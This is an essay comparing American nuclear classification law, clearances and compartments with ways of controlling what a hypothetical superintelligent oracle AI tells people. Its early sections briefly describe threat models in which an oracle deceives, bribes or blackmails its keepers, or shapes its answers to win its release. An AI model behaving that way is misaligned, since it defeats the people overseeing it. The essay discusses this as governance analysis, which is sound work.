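# Nuclear classification as a model for controlling what a superintelligent oracle tells people

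## Why compare an oracle's answers with nuclear secrets?

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that does nothing but answer questions. A superintelligent oracle would be far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. No such system exists, but if somebody built one, some of its true answers could be as dangerous as the design of a nuclear weapon. Its owners or their government would have to decide who may read those answers. The United States has faced a similar decision about nuclear physics and engineering since the 1940s. Its law treats information on nuclear weapons as secret from the moment the information exists, whoever produced it, and officials decide who may see it. American nuclear secrecy is therefore an obvious precedent for controlling what an oracle tells people, and its record is long enough to examine.

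### What an oracle is

The usual definition of an oracle, an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions, comes from *Thinking inside the box*, by the Oxford researchers Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012). They saw no strong reason why AI should stop at the human level, and they worried that a system well above it would have great power to steer the future according to flawed goals. A general solution had proved harder than expected, so they examined the narrower case of an oracle and found that even this presents considerable challenges.

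Nick Bostrom, the philosopher among the three, returned to the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 15*, he sorts advanced AIs into "castes", one of which is the oracle. A pocket calculator already counts as a superintelligent oracle for a very narrow field. The guide also notes that whoever can make a good oracle can probably make a generally capable AI. Restricting the AI to answering questions is then the builder's choice, and another builder may choose differently.

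In a lecture at Gresham College, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) says that Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds across many broad domains, and that Bostrom concedes the definition is vague. Wilks explains that the breadth matters because machines have long beaten people at single tasks, from arithmetic to chess.

An oracle confined to answering questions cannot act directly, but if it has goals of its own, it can still pursue them through what it tells people. It might deceive, bribe or blackmail its keepers, or choose answers whose side effects lead to its release. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, had already warned that a superintelligence with only a text interface might persuade people to release it.

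An honest oracle is still dangerous, because someone can ask it how to make a weapon and use the correct answer to do harm. *From Superinelligence*, a set of unsigned notes on Bostrom's chapter, describes an oracle as a source of great power for its operator, with limited protection against the operator using it foolishly. Secrecy rules can help against dangerous readers but do very little about a deceitful machine, so the comparison with nuclear secrets makes sense only for an oracle whose answers are true.

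The same notes list some restricted designs: an oracle for one subject, such as mathematics; an oracle that replies only with yes, no or a probability; and an oracle that refuses to answer whenever it predicts that the answer would have disastrous consequences. The last comes closest to an automatic censor, though somebody still has to decide what counts as a disaster and for whom.

### Information hazards

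Bostrom's 2011 paper defines the general term "information hazard" as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. The definition excludes lies and mistakes. It doesn't imply that the information does more harm than good, a question Bostrom expressly sets aside.

He divides these hazards partly by the form the information takes, and several of his examples are nuclear. A blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon is a data hazard because the danger lies in its specific, detailed content. The thought of using a fission reaction to make a bomb is an idea hazard. It fits in a sentence, but it may be enough guidance for a suitably prepared developer, who can work out the details. Sometimes just showing that something is possible helps a rival repeat it. News that a bomb has gone off can't be locked up the way a blueprint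 can. If an oracle were asked whether some weapon could work, a one-word "yes" would be news of the same kind.

Attention hazards are even harder for a censor to handle. The facts may already be public, and the risk comes from drawing attention to them. An adversary has a huge number of possible ways of doing harm to search through, and anything that narrows the search helps him. Bostrom observes that clumsy suppression can narrow it, because an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. An oracle that answered freely on most subjects but refused a few would create the same problem, because a patient user could work out which subjects it refused to discuss.

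Bostrom also distinguishes information that strengthens a particular enemy from what he calls a development hazard, where progress in a field creates capabilities that are prone to accidents or to abuse by many kinds of people. The distinction is vague, as he says, but it affects the design of a secrecy system. A government worried about one rival state may be content to stay a few years ahead. If it worries that anyone might misuse an answer, a lead over that rival offers little protection, and the government also has to worry about its own staff.

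Bostrom writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is no response, because ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater. He adds that policies to restrict information have often served special interests, and he cites the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who held that access to classified information is many insiders' main source of power. Bostrom also mentions an option short of censorship, investing less in discovering certain things. For an oracle, that would mean not asking some questions, so there would be no answers to protect.

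### The analogy as three claims

People who propose to treat an oracle's answers like nuclear secrets rely on three claims:

1. Some knowledge is dangerous whoever produces it.
2. A state can identify that knowledge.
3. Limiting who holds the knowledge buys useful time.

A working bomb design is equally useful to a bomb-maker whether it comes from a government laboratory, a student or a machine, so a law that protects only the government's own papers leaves a gap, which could include designs on an AI company's server. But the danger also depends on what else the reader has. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb from a design without uranium or plutonium, and governments have controlled those materials as well as the information. People would also need rare materials or a large factory to do harm with some of an oracle's answers. With others, such as a piece of software, they might need nothing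 more, in which case secrecy would be the only barrier.

Officials would find it harder to identify dangerous answers from an oracle than dangerous information about nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are one subject, and experts know roughly which parts of it are dangerous. An oracle would answer questions on any subject, faster than a committee could read the answers. Sometimes the answers would be too advanced for any reviewer to follow, so reviewers could hardly say what somebody might do with them. Officials could classify whole fields, but they would then also withhold the medicine and engineering that people wanted from the oracle.

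No secrecy system can guarantee that a secret will last for ever. Spies may steal it, insiders may leak it, and outsiders may discover the same thing themselves. The holders can hope only for a delay, which is useful only if they do something with it, such as building a defence or negotiating an agreement. Bostrom conjectured in a 2011 paper that military secrets might leak faster as the gap between the leader and everyone else grows, so that a country could not keep its weapons much more than one generation ahead of its rivals'. If he is right, an oracle's owners would have trouble keeping its answers secret, since it could quickly put them many generations ahead. The delay would also end, even without a leak, if someone else had an oracle of their own.

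Each claim can be false while the others are true. Dangerous knowledge may exist without any official recognising it in time, and even if a government does recognise it, the secret may still get out within months.

### Who draws on the nuclear precedent

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history or governance, and groups them by the problem they address. Some examine how scientists and governments tried to control nuclear technology in the years around the first bomb, when they could only guess at its effects. Others draw on Cold War strategy, especially deterrence. A large group discusses international bodies, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as the most popular model, though a much-criticised one. The newest group draws lessons about risk thresholds, inspection and liability from the regulation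 of nuclear power plants.

Control over what people may know is a smaller theme in these works, and Hatz finds secrecy contested where it does appear. Katja Grace, who studied the physicist Leó Szilárd's campaign to keep fission research out of the journals, judged the campaign a limited or ambiguous success at best. Toby Ord took Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs, as a reason to distrust any AI plan that depends on keeping a secret. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argued that secrecy can damage deliberation inside organisations and trust between states.

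Several of the proposals in Hatz's review control physical things instead, with advanced computer chips in place of uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states track chips and deter one another from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening sabotage. It also calls for guarding the weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Finally, it proposes that AI companies detect and prevent malicious use, much as firms that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens and refuse those orders. This measure is close to control over answers, but it is modelled on a practice in biology.

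Other authors cite the law of nuclear secrecy directly. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) list the rule that nuclear information is secret from the moment it is created among the precedents for protecting the algorithms behind advanced AI. The institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), cites the same rule in support of restricting research that leads towards superintelligence. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts such research and bans very large training runs. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act, the statute behind the rule, as a ready precedent for classifying sensitive AI research.

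Proposals to classify AI research are meant to keep people from learning how to build a dangerous AI. The methods for building one form a fairly definite body of knowledge, as bomb design does. A finished oracle's answers are not limited in this way, so an argument for classifying AI research does not automatically apply to them.

### Objections to the analogy

In her September 2026 essay *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She identifies three points that earlier critics neglected: command and control, the comparison of nuclear safety with AI safety, and the Manhattan Project framing.

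On command and control, Gibbons compares an American president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch with the ability of an AI company's head to decide, more or less alone, to release a powerful model. She accepts that the comparison is a useful warning against giving one person so much responsibility, but argues that it fails because the harm comes about differently. Nuclear weapons could kill multitudes within half an hour of an order, whereas a released model causes harm later, when individuals use it maliciously at scale. The nuclear world also has no counterpart to giving the public such a capability.

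This is a stronger objection to comparing AI with a weapon than to comparing an oracle's answers with weapon secrets. An oracle's answer, like a stolen bomb design, does nothing until somebody uses it. The comparison is harder to apply to public release, because nuclear officials never had to run a service for millions of customers and hold back only the dangerous replies. An oracle's owner would presumably want to sell most of what the oracle knows.

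Gibbons cites two official backers of the Manhattan Project framing. In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme on the Manhattan model to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons's own aim is to give the government space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. The framing could also distort decisions about what to keep secret, because officials who believe they are in a race have a reason to classify whatever keeps them ahead. Those answers may be very different from the ones that would be dangerous in anybody's hands.

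AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* raises a more common objection, that policy built on the nuclear comparison is conceptually flawed because AI is a general-purpose technology. For an oracle, this objection casts doubt on the claim that a state can identify dangerous knowledge, which is much more plausible for one branch of physics than for everything a superintelligence might say. Other familiar objections matter less here, such as the contrast critics often draw between intangible software and tangible uranium. Nuclear secrets were always intangible too, and a spy could memorize some of them.

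The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, distrusts historical analogy itself. He argues that people who are uncertain about the present turn to history and tend to find a story with a reassuring end. In the nuclear case, the story is that statesmen managed the arms race and the West won the Cold War. People can make the same mistake about secrecy by giving classification too much credit for how few countries have nuclear weapons, since treaties, cost and the scarcity of bomb material may explain much of it.

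Hatz answers critics of the analogy by looking at how it is used. Few of the works she read depend on a close likeness between the two technologies. Some take concepts from nuclear strategy, some use the boldness of early plans for international control to widen the range of policies that people will discuss, and some look for things that failed. When looking for failures, a difference can be as instructive as a similarity, because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. She also repeats a caution from Zaidi and Dafoe, which applies to both supporters and critics of the analogy, that the nuclear age happened once and nobody can rerun it without the secrecy to see what would have changed.

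## How can information be secret from the moment it exists?

In 1946 the US Congress defined a category of nuclear information called Restricted Data and made everything in it secret unless officials later chose to release it. So a new fact about bomb design is secret before any official has marked it or even read it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified", though neither phrase is in the statute.

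### From the Manhattan Project to the Act

During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project kept its existence secret, and only about twenty officials had formal access to information from every part of it. In practice, everything the project produced was born secret. The classification specialist Quist writes in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* that officials gave little thought to the principles of classification until around the end of the war, when they considered releasing some information.

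The government published the first large release, the Smyth Report, in August 1945, within days of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The physicist Henry Smyth described how the project was organised and the scientific principles behind the bomb. The technical specifications and the basic physical properties of the heavy elements stayed secret. Scientists who had worked on the project could now discuss whatever was in the report, and they could infer that the rest was forbidden. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, warned in a foreword that anyone who disclosed more without permission risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act. The historian Alex Wellerstein concludes in *Restricted Data* that "disclosure could be a form of control as well", a line quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' review of the book. An official release shows scientists what they may discuss,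 but foreign readers can also use it to see which subjects are still secret.

In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill that would have left basic science free and restricted only "related technical information". Many nuclear scientists wanted this, and Enrico Fermi warned that the United States would lose its scientific lead if the government controlled research. The bill treated a result as basic science and the technique for achieving it as technical information, but nobody could clearly separate the two. One witness told the senators that in his experience they ran into one another "in indescribable confusion".

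Early in 1946, news broke of Soviet atomic spying in the United States and Canada. The secretary of war, Robert Patterson, told McMahon's committee that the Espionage Act had gaps. It did not clearly prohibit people from passing on military information by word of mouth unless prosecutors could show subversive intent, and it did not cover military information that private individuals had discovered themselves.

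In April the committee gave up the distinction between science and technique. It retitled the section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and created the category of Restricted Data. Conservatives in the House wanted even stricter rules, such as a unanimous vote before any release, and the bill survived one motion by nine votes. It became law on 1 August 1946. A new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, took control of the secrets, and the Department of Energy inherited that control in 1977.

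Congress replaced the Act in 1954, when American companies wanted to build power reactors and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. The new Act let far more people see nuclear information but hardly changed the definition of what was secret.

### What "all data" covers

Since 1954 Restricted Data has meant "all data" on any of three subjects:

1. atomic weapons: their design, their manufacture and their use;
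2. the making of special nuclear material, which is chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
3. energy production that relies on such material.

The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* gives an official definition under which the category excludes only information that officials have declassified or otherwise removed from it.

The born-secret reading follows from the wording. Congress wrote "all data" without limiting it to the government's own data, so the source of the information makes no difference. Information leaves the category only by official decision, so a fact that nobody has yet ruled on is still in it. Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that the government can declassify Restricted Data but has no power to turn information into it, though he notes that officials do have to judge whether a particular item fits the definition.

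Most American secrets arise differently, under an executive order, a set of instructions from the president. An official with special authority must decide that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and the government must own or control the information or have had it produced. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) counts 1,661 officials with this authority. The information is not classified until one of them acts. The New York City Bar Association drew this contrast in 1967 by describing ordinary defence information as "born free".

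In Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), Steven Aftergood gives the example of a private citizen who thinks of a nuclear weapon design and scribbles it on a napkin. Under the born-secret reading, the government could claim a lawful right to the napkin. Quist also points out the oddity that someone without a clearance could create Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it.

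### Did Congress mean to cover private citizens?

The Commission assumed from the start that the law covered private atomic work, but its own lawyers and the Justice Department were less sure. In 1947 the attorney general, Tom Clark, wrote that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover all atomic development, whether or not the government sponsored it. He admitted difficulties in applying the law to private work, and suggested an amendment to make clear that the source of the information did not matter. The Commission passed his letter to Congress, which did nothing.

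The question hardly arose in the 1950s, because almost everyone doing sensitive nuclear work had a contract or an access agreement with the Commission. By 1964 more companies were working on their own, and the Commission's staff drafted a regulation for what they came to call "Private Restricted Data". Wayne Barrett, a lawyer at the Justice Department, objected in 1965 that controlling private ideas was a drastic step, which he would have expected Congress to mention openly. He read several of the Act's powers over information as applying only to people who had dealings with the Commission. Franklin Parks, the Commission's lawyer, conceded that this had "substantial merit", but argued that Barrett had ignored the mood of 1945 and 1946, when the public wanted above all to protect the secret of the bomb.

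The Justice Department eventually accepted the draft, provided that it did not mention criminal penalties. When the Commission published it in 1967, the New York City Bar Association replied that the reports and hearings on both Acts did not discuss data from people with no government connection. The definition did not mention sources, and the association called this omission "fragile support" for such a large restriction on private individuals. It also thought the regulation was unconstitutional. The Commission revised the draft, met the same objections and shelved it in 1969.

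Congress clearly meant to keep the wartime project's information secret until officials released it. Wellerstein also traces nuclear secrecy to that project, during which the government controlled nearly all nuclear information. The evidence that Congress meant to bind outsiders is much weaker. Patterson had warned the senators about private discoveries, and the words "all data" would address his worry, but there is no sign that the senators chose them for that reason. Congress has also had decades to correct the Commission's reading and has not done so.

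### Offences and injunctions

Having a secret idea is not a crime under the Act. The main offences, in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* and *Receipt of Restricted Data*, concern passing the information on or acquiring it, and they depend on what the person intended or had reason to believe.

| Who | What they do | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Communicates Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison, a fine of $100,000, or both |
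| Anyone | Communicates Restricted Data | Reason to believe that the data will be used to do either of these things | Ten years in prison, a fine of $50,000, or both |
| Anyone | Acquires Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison, a fine of $100,000, or both |
| Present or former officials, soldiers, contractors and licensees, or anyone who conspires to disclose or receive the data | Communicates it to an unauthorised person | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data is restricted and the recipient unauthorised | A fine of $12,500 |

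The crimes therefore cover much less than the definition does. A hobbyist who publishes an essay on enriching uranium may be revealing Restricted Data, but to convict him under the second row of the table, a prosecutor has to prove he had reason to believe somebody would use it to harm the United States or benefit a foreign country. An insider is easier to convict because his motive doesn't matter, but the penalty is only a fine.

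The government can also act before someone discloses the information. If the department judges that someone is about to violate the Act, the attorney general may ask a court for an injunction, an order that forbids the disclosure. The government did this in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

### One item's path through the system

Suppose an engineer at a weapons laboratory calculates a new figure for part of a bomb. The figure is Restricted Data because of its subject. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) asserts authority over this category across the whole government. The figure also needs a level. The Act has none, so officials borrowed the three levels of ordinary classification. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could be expected to damage national security, Secret if the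 damage could be expected to be serious, and Top Secret if it could be expected to be exceptionally grave. The engineer's report might be marked Secret Restricted Data.

The person who marks the report looks up the topic in a classification guide, an official list of topics with the category and level of each, or copies the marking from an earlier document that contains the same information. This process, called derivative classification, doesn't involve working out the likely damage again. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* gives the people who do this for nuclear documents the title Restricted Data Classifier. Each later report that repeats the figure needs the same marking, so one secret can spread through thousands of documents.

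If the guide has no entry for the figure, the engineer has to send it to the department for a ruling. An earlier version of the rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data Information*, required him to protect it as at least Confidential in the meantime. The department then makes its decision and adds the topic to the guide if necessary. The law therefore covers the discovery from the first moment, even though the people who apply it learn what to do about the discovery only later.

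Classification guides can be poorly written. In 2024 the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises ordinary classification, examined nine guides from three bodies outside the nuclear programme and found faults in eight. Three either gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much of the decision to the reader. The office also checked 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34%, most often a missing list of sources. Many of these errors were clerical, but they show how hard it is to apply even written rules consistently.

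The figure stays secret until officials release it. The 1946 Act let them declassify information only if publishing it would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". The 1954 test, still in force in the U.S. Code's *Control of Information*, is whether they can publish it without "undue risk", which lets them accept some danger in return for a benefit. The law also requires them to keep their guides and the remaining secrets under continuous review. Officials declassify facts rather than individual documents, so one decision can release many documents, according to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions*.

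The Energy and Defense departments can also jointly transfer facts about the military use of nuclear weapons from Restricted Data to a category confusingly named Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret but open to soldiers with ordinary military clearances. A 2013 change, recorded in the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, lets them move weapon-design information back to Restricted Data.

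Public release is harder to reverse. For decades officials read the Act as forbidding them to reclassify anything they had declassified. They later concluded that some of what they had released between 1955 and 1978 had helped other countries towards a bomb, and India's nuclear explosion in 1974 added to the worry. In 1981 Congress partly remedied this by letting the department restrict certain unclassified nuclear information, though such restrictions cannot recall copies that people abroad already have.

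How much information is released also depends on who is in charge. Hazel O'Leary, energy secretary from 1993 to 1997, released a complete list of American nuclear tests, the size of the plutonium and highly enriched uranium stockpiles, and most of the secret research on one approach to fusion. Other secretaries released far less under the same Act. The Federation of American Scientists' reviewer, who observed her campaign closely, concludes that an agency head committed to openness does more for reform than a better-worded regulation.

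### How many decisions, and at what cost

According to Price (2017), in *National Archives*, agencies reported 39,240 original decisions, which create new secrets, and 55,206,368 derivative decisions, which repeat earlier ones, for government secrets of all kinds in fiscal year 2016, one of the last years with a published count. That is about 1,400 derivative decisions for every original one. Restricted Data needs no original decision, so the count of original decisions doesn't measure how many nuclear secrets came into existence.

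The oversight office put the cost of the whole system for the following year at more than $18.39 billion (infoDOCKET 2018). The office's director at the time, Mark Bradley, then announced a reform of its data collection that would take several years. In its report for 2024, the office counts classifiers but not their decisions, and warns that the cost figures vary too much to support firm conclusions. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and just over $983 million in 2024. The office could not tell whether spending had changed that much or agencies had changed their accounting.

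According to the same report, the equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff work mainly on declassification, 539 of them on freedom-of-information requests. The Public Interest Declassification Board, an official advisory body, spent part of 2025 on ways to use AI for this work.

### SILEX and private research on isotope separation

Most natural uranium is the wrong isotope, or variety of atom, for a bomb. Separating the useful isotope is one of the hardest parts of making a nuclear weapon. It also yields fuel for power stations, so private companies have a reason to seek cheaper methods. In 1960, several American firms asked to work on one method, the gas centrifuge. The Commission at first allowed private research under its security rules. Later in the decade, it asked four companies to stop, and they did.

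The government departed from the born-secret principle for newer methods of isotope separation. Researchers may work openly and without a clearance until a method shows "reasonable potential" to separate practical quantities of special nuclear material, at which point the restrictions apply. Quist jokes that such information is classified at "adolescence" instead of at birth. In a 1972 public notice, the Commission told "any person" working on isotope separation to report as soon as he had demonstrated a process, so that officials could tell him what was secret. The arrangement depends on researchers knowing about the rule and reporting their own work.

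SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation) is the best-known case. Australian scientists developed the method in 1992, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process*, and an American enrichment company, USEC, acquired it. The two countries signed a cooperation agreement in May 2000 to help bring it to market in the United States. Silex Systems' *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology* reports that both governments classified the technology in June 2001. American officials said that a cheaper way of enriching uranium for power stations could also help someone enrich it for weapons. The owners did not contest the decision, and a department official described the process as "non-adversarial".

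The department was following a rule it had adopted in 1998, after public-interest groups criticised the idea of private Restricted Data. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Privately generated restricted data* (2013), only the secretary of energy or the deputy secretary can classify privately generated information. One of them must do so personally and in writing, and the department must announce the decision in the government's official journal. The rule is hard to reconcile with the born-secret theory. If private information is secret from birth, no official needs to classify it, yet the department had in practice brought that decision back for private citizens. The announcement also revealed that American officials took this laser method seriously, which is the kind of hint that Bostrom warned about.

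SILEX was the first case under the 1998 rule but not the first of its kind. Secrecy News corrected its claim that SILEX was unique after a department official recalled at least one other private technology, also based on lasers. A former official added the case of KMS Fusion, whose research on using lasers to ignite small pellets of fusion fuel had alarmed the Commission around 1970 because it might help weapon designers. The Commission had shelved its regulation on private data, so it dealt with KMS through a contract in which no money changed hands. As with SILEX, the company was willing to cooperate. Such companies need licences and sometimes government data, which gives them more reason to agree than a journalist or a hobbyist has.

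### What the rule would do to an oracle

Suppose a legislature copied the 1946 model by listing the dangerous fields and making every answer in them secret until officials released it. An answer would then be secret as soon as the oracle produced it, before anyone had read it. The customer who asked could not lawfully see it, and neither could the owner's staff unless they had clearances. Whether the present Act covers an AI's output is a separate question.

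The main advantage of such a rule is that slow reviewers would not cause leaks. Under ordinary classification, an official must act before information becomes secret, and an oracle could give out thousands of answers while he was reading the first. Under the born-secret rule, those answers would be withheld until officials reviewed them, which might take a long time. After the Commission took over the wartime project's papers in January 1947, it needed more than a year to release any substantial amount of information, even though it had a fixed set of documents in one field. An oracle would keep producing new answers. Officials could ask it to sort them, but they would then be relying on the machine they were meant to control.

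Someone would also have to write the list. In 1967, the Commission's lawyers narrowed their definitions of private Restricted Data in response to the charge that they were vague, and colleagues complained that the new definitions left too many loopholes. Whoever wrote an oracle's list would face the same choice between vagueness and loopholes, with far more subjects to cover and without knowing what the oracle was about to discover.

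The 1946 definition did have one feature worth copying. Congress listed purposes, such as making bomb material, rather than methods. The definition therefore covered enrichment by laser, although nobody had built a laser yet. A list of harmful purposes could cover new methods an oracle finds for doing known kinds of harm, but not kinds of harm that nobody had thought of. A committee listing dangerous subjects in 1937 would have had no reason to include uranium, because chemists in Berlin did not discover nuclear fission until December 1938.

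## How do clearances and compartments limit who knows?

Once information is classified, American officials apply two separate tests to decide who may know it. The first is a clearance, an official finding, after an investigation, that the government may trust a person with classified information up to a given level. The second is need-to-know, the rule that a cleared person sees only what their work requires.

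The Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022), the order that governs nuclear clearances, requires people to have a clearance and a need to know, and to sign a promise of secrecy. Nobody gets access through rank or a clearance alone. An engineer cleared for the most sensitive nuclear secrets has no right to read a colleague's report on an unrelated weapon. Clearance is meant to keep out people who might betray secrets, and need-to-know limits how much any one person can betray if investigators wrongly trusted them.

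A few people are exempt from either the investigation or the need-to-know requirement. Members of Congress and federal judges need no investigation because they hold office under the Constitution, but the department still checks whether they need to know a particular secret. It can waive the need-to-know requirement for some former senior appointees.

### L and Q clearances

Background checks on staff became common with the Manhattan Project. The project's grades of access, P, S and Q, apparently took their letters from its Personnel Security Questionnaire, according to ClearanceJobs' *The FOIA Process Demystified* (2023). The Energy Department still uses Q for its higher clearance, and L has replaced P and S.

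An L clearance covers Restricted Data only at the Confidential level, along with ordinary defence secrets up to Secret. A Q clearance covers Restricted Data at every level. People from other departments can use their ordinary clearances if they have also had a briefing on nuclear information. The Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026) sets out what each group may see, provided that they need to know it:

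| Information on nuclear weapons | L | Q | Secret clearance and nuclear briefing | Top Secret clearance and nuclear briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential Restricted Data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secret Restricted Data | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Top Secret Restricted Data | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Critical design information | No | Yes | No | Only after a further briefing |

A soldier with a Secret clearance and a briefing can therefore read Secret Restricted Data that an L holder can't, although the government's new vetting standards require the same tier of investigation for both clearances. The two departments give different access to people they have vetted equally.

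### What investigators look for

A person can apply for a clearance only if an agency sponsors them for a particular job. They fill in a long questionnaire about their life. In most cases the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then investigates, and officials at the sponsoring agency decide whether to grant the clearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) lists the 13 subjects those officials consider. Several concern loyalty, such as allegiance to the United States and foreign influence. Others concern weaknesses that somebody could exploit or that suggest poor judgement, including debt, drink, drugs, sexual behaviour and criminal conduct. A problem in one subject doesn't automatically disqualify an applicant, and officials consider how recent the conduct was and whether it formed a pattern.

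Some investigations include a polygraph. The U.S. Code's *Safeguards and Security Matters* requires the Energy Department to run a polygraph programme against espionage and to take account of a review by the National Academy of Sciences. That review, published in 2003, found the polygraph too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees. Investigators can check debts and arrests more reliably, but a spy motivated by belief may have neither.

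Only American citizens can hold a clearance. The Energy Department may give limited access to a foreigner with rare skills it urgently needs if no qualified citizen is available. Even then, he may see only what the government could release to his own country. Enrico Fermi was an Italian citizen until 1944, and Italy was at war with the United States when he led the building of the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942. Under today's rule he could hardly have worked on the project.

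### How many people, and how long they wait

About 4.2 million people held security clearances in October 2019, nearly 1.4 million of them at Top Secret, according to the Congressional Research Service. That was still the latest public count for the whole government when the service wrote in 2023. More recent figures cover only the Defense Department. ClearanceJobs reports that by early fiscal year 2026 about 5.5 million people were eligible for access to the department's secrets, but only 2.2 to 2.4 million were in jobs that gave them access.

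The larger figure needs some caution because, as the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) notes, it includes people who have left but remain eligible, and omits four intelligence agencies. The Energy Department forbids its staff to process clearances just to build a pool of cleared employees, but such a pool has formed across the government as people change jobs. Most people the Department of War has found trustworthy currently have no access to its secrets.

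Getting a clearance is slow. In September 2026 ClearanceJobs reported that defence contractors waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 for Secret. In both cases, the decision took longer than the investigation. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives shorter times for the government as a whole in the first three months of 2026, about 148 days for the tier that includes Top Secret and 85 for the tier that includes Secret. These figures exclude the slowest tenth of cases but are still about twice the targets of 75 and 40 days.

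In *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, found that a calculation error had made official published waiting times too short from 2020 to 2024. Its auditors checked about 300 statistics from seven agencies and found 63% inaccurate or incomplete. Five of the agencies had given two different answers to the same question about how many cleared people they had.

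Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, opened in April 1943 and tested one 27 months later. A recruit who waited 243 days for a clearance would have missed almost a third of that time. Agencies can grant temporary access in urgent cases, which lets the recruit start sooner but requires trusting him before the investigation is finished.

Officials also have to notice when a trusted person changes. They used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances at least every five years. In June 2026 the main investigating agency ended almost all of these reviews in favour of continuous vetting, in which computers check records and alert officials to possible problems. Somebody then has to investigate the alerts, and the backlog of these investigations tripled in one quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000.

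### Compartments

A compartment is a set of secrets open only to people on a separate list, whatever their clearance. The best-known compartments protect intelligence sources and methods, or especially sensitive military projects. With a compartment, anyone can check the list to see who has a need to know, instead of relying on the judgement of each person who holds a document.

Nuclear weapon information has its own access categories. The Federation of American Scientists describes Critical Nuclear Weapon Design Information, the last row of the table above, as an "access limiter" used mainly in the Defense Department. The Energy Department sorts some information further into categories called Sigmas. An older Department of Defense document says these are meant to separate information by working group and make need-to-know easier to enforce.

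Three Sigmas are still active. Sigmas 14 and 15 cover the devices that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon, and the vulnerabilities of those devices. The Department of Energy's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) requires staff to have a separate authorisation to see either. Sigma 20 covers certain crude or improvised bombs. Information in all three would be especially useful to people without a state's resources, who might steal a finished weapon or try to build a simple one.

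The department abolished ten Sigmas in 2011 and another, Sigma 18, in August 2026. Sigma 18 had covered complete weapon designs and the computer codes used to develop them. The designs and codes are still secret, and readers still need the right clearance and a reason to see them, but there is no longer a separate Sigma list. Each compartment needs its own markings and checks and makes it harder for designers to read one another's work.

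### Groves and Los Alamos

General Groves regarded compartments as the heart of security. His rule, as he described it in his 1962 memoir, was to tell each man everything he needed to know for his job and nothing else. Under this rule, operators at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, watched dials and turned knobs without knowing what they were making, and scientists needed permission to discuss their results with colleagues at another laboratory. Groves also thought the rule saved time, because it kept scientists from working on problems that other people were already solving.

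J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, persuaded Groves to make an exception. Designing the bomb took physicists, chemists, metallurgists and explosives experts, and none of them could tell in advance which of the others' results would matter. Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium where the scientific staff could hear about the whole laboratory's main problems. In return they accepted strict isolation on a remote mesa, where censors read their mail and they needed permission to travel. Groves disliked the colloquium but tolerated it.

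Even with this exception, some scientists found the rules too strict. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's first deputy, resigned after about six weeks and said the security policy upset him most. He thought it would cripple an already difficult job.

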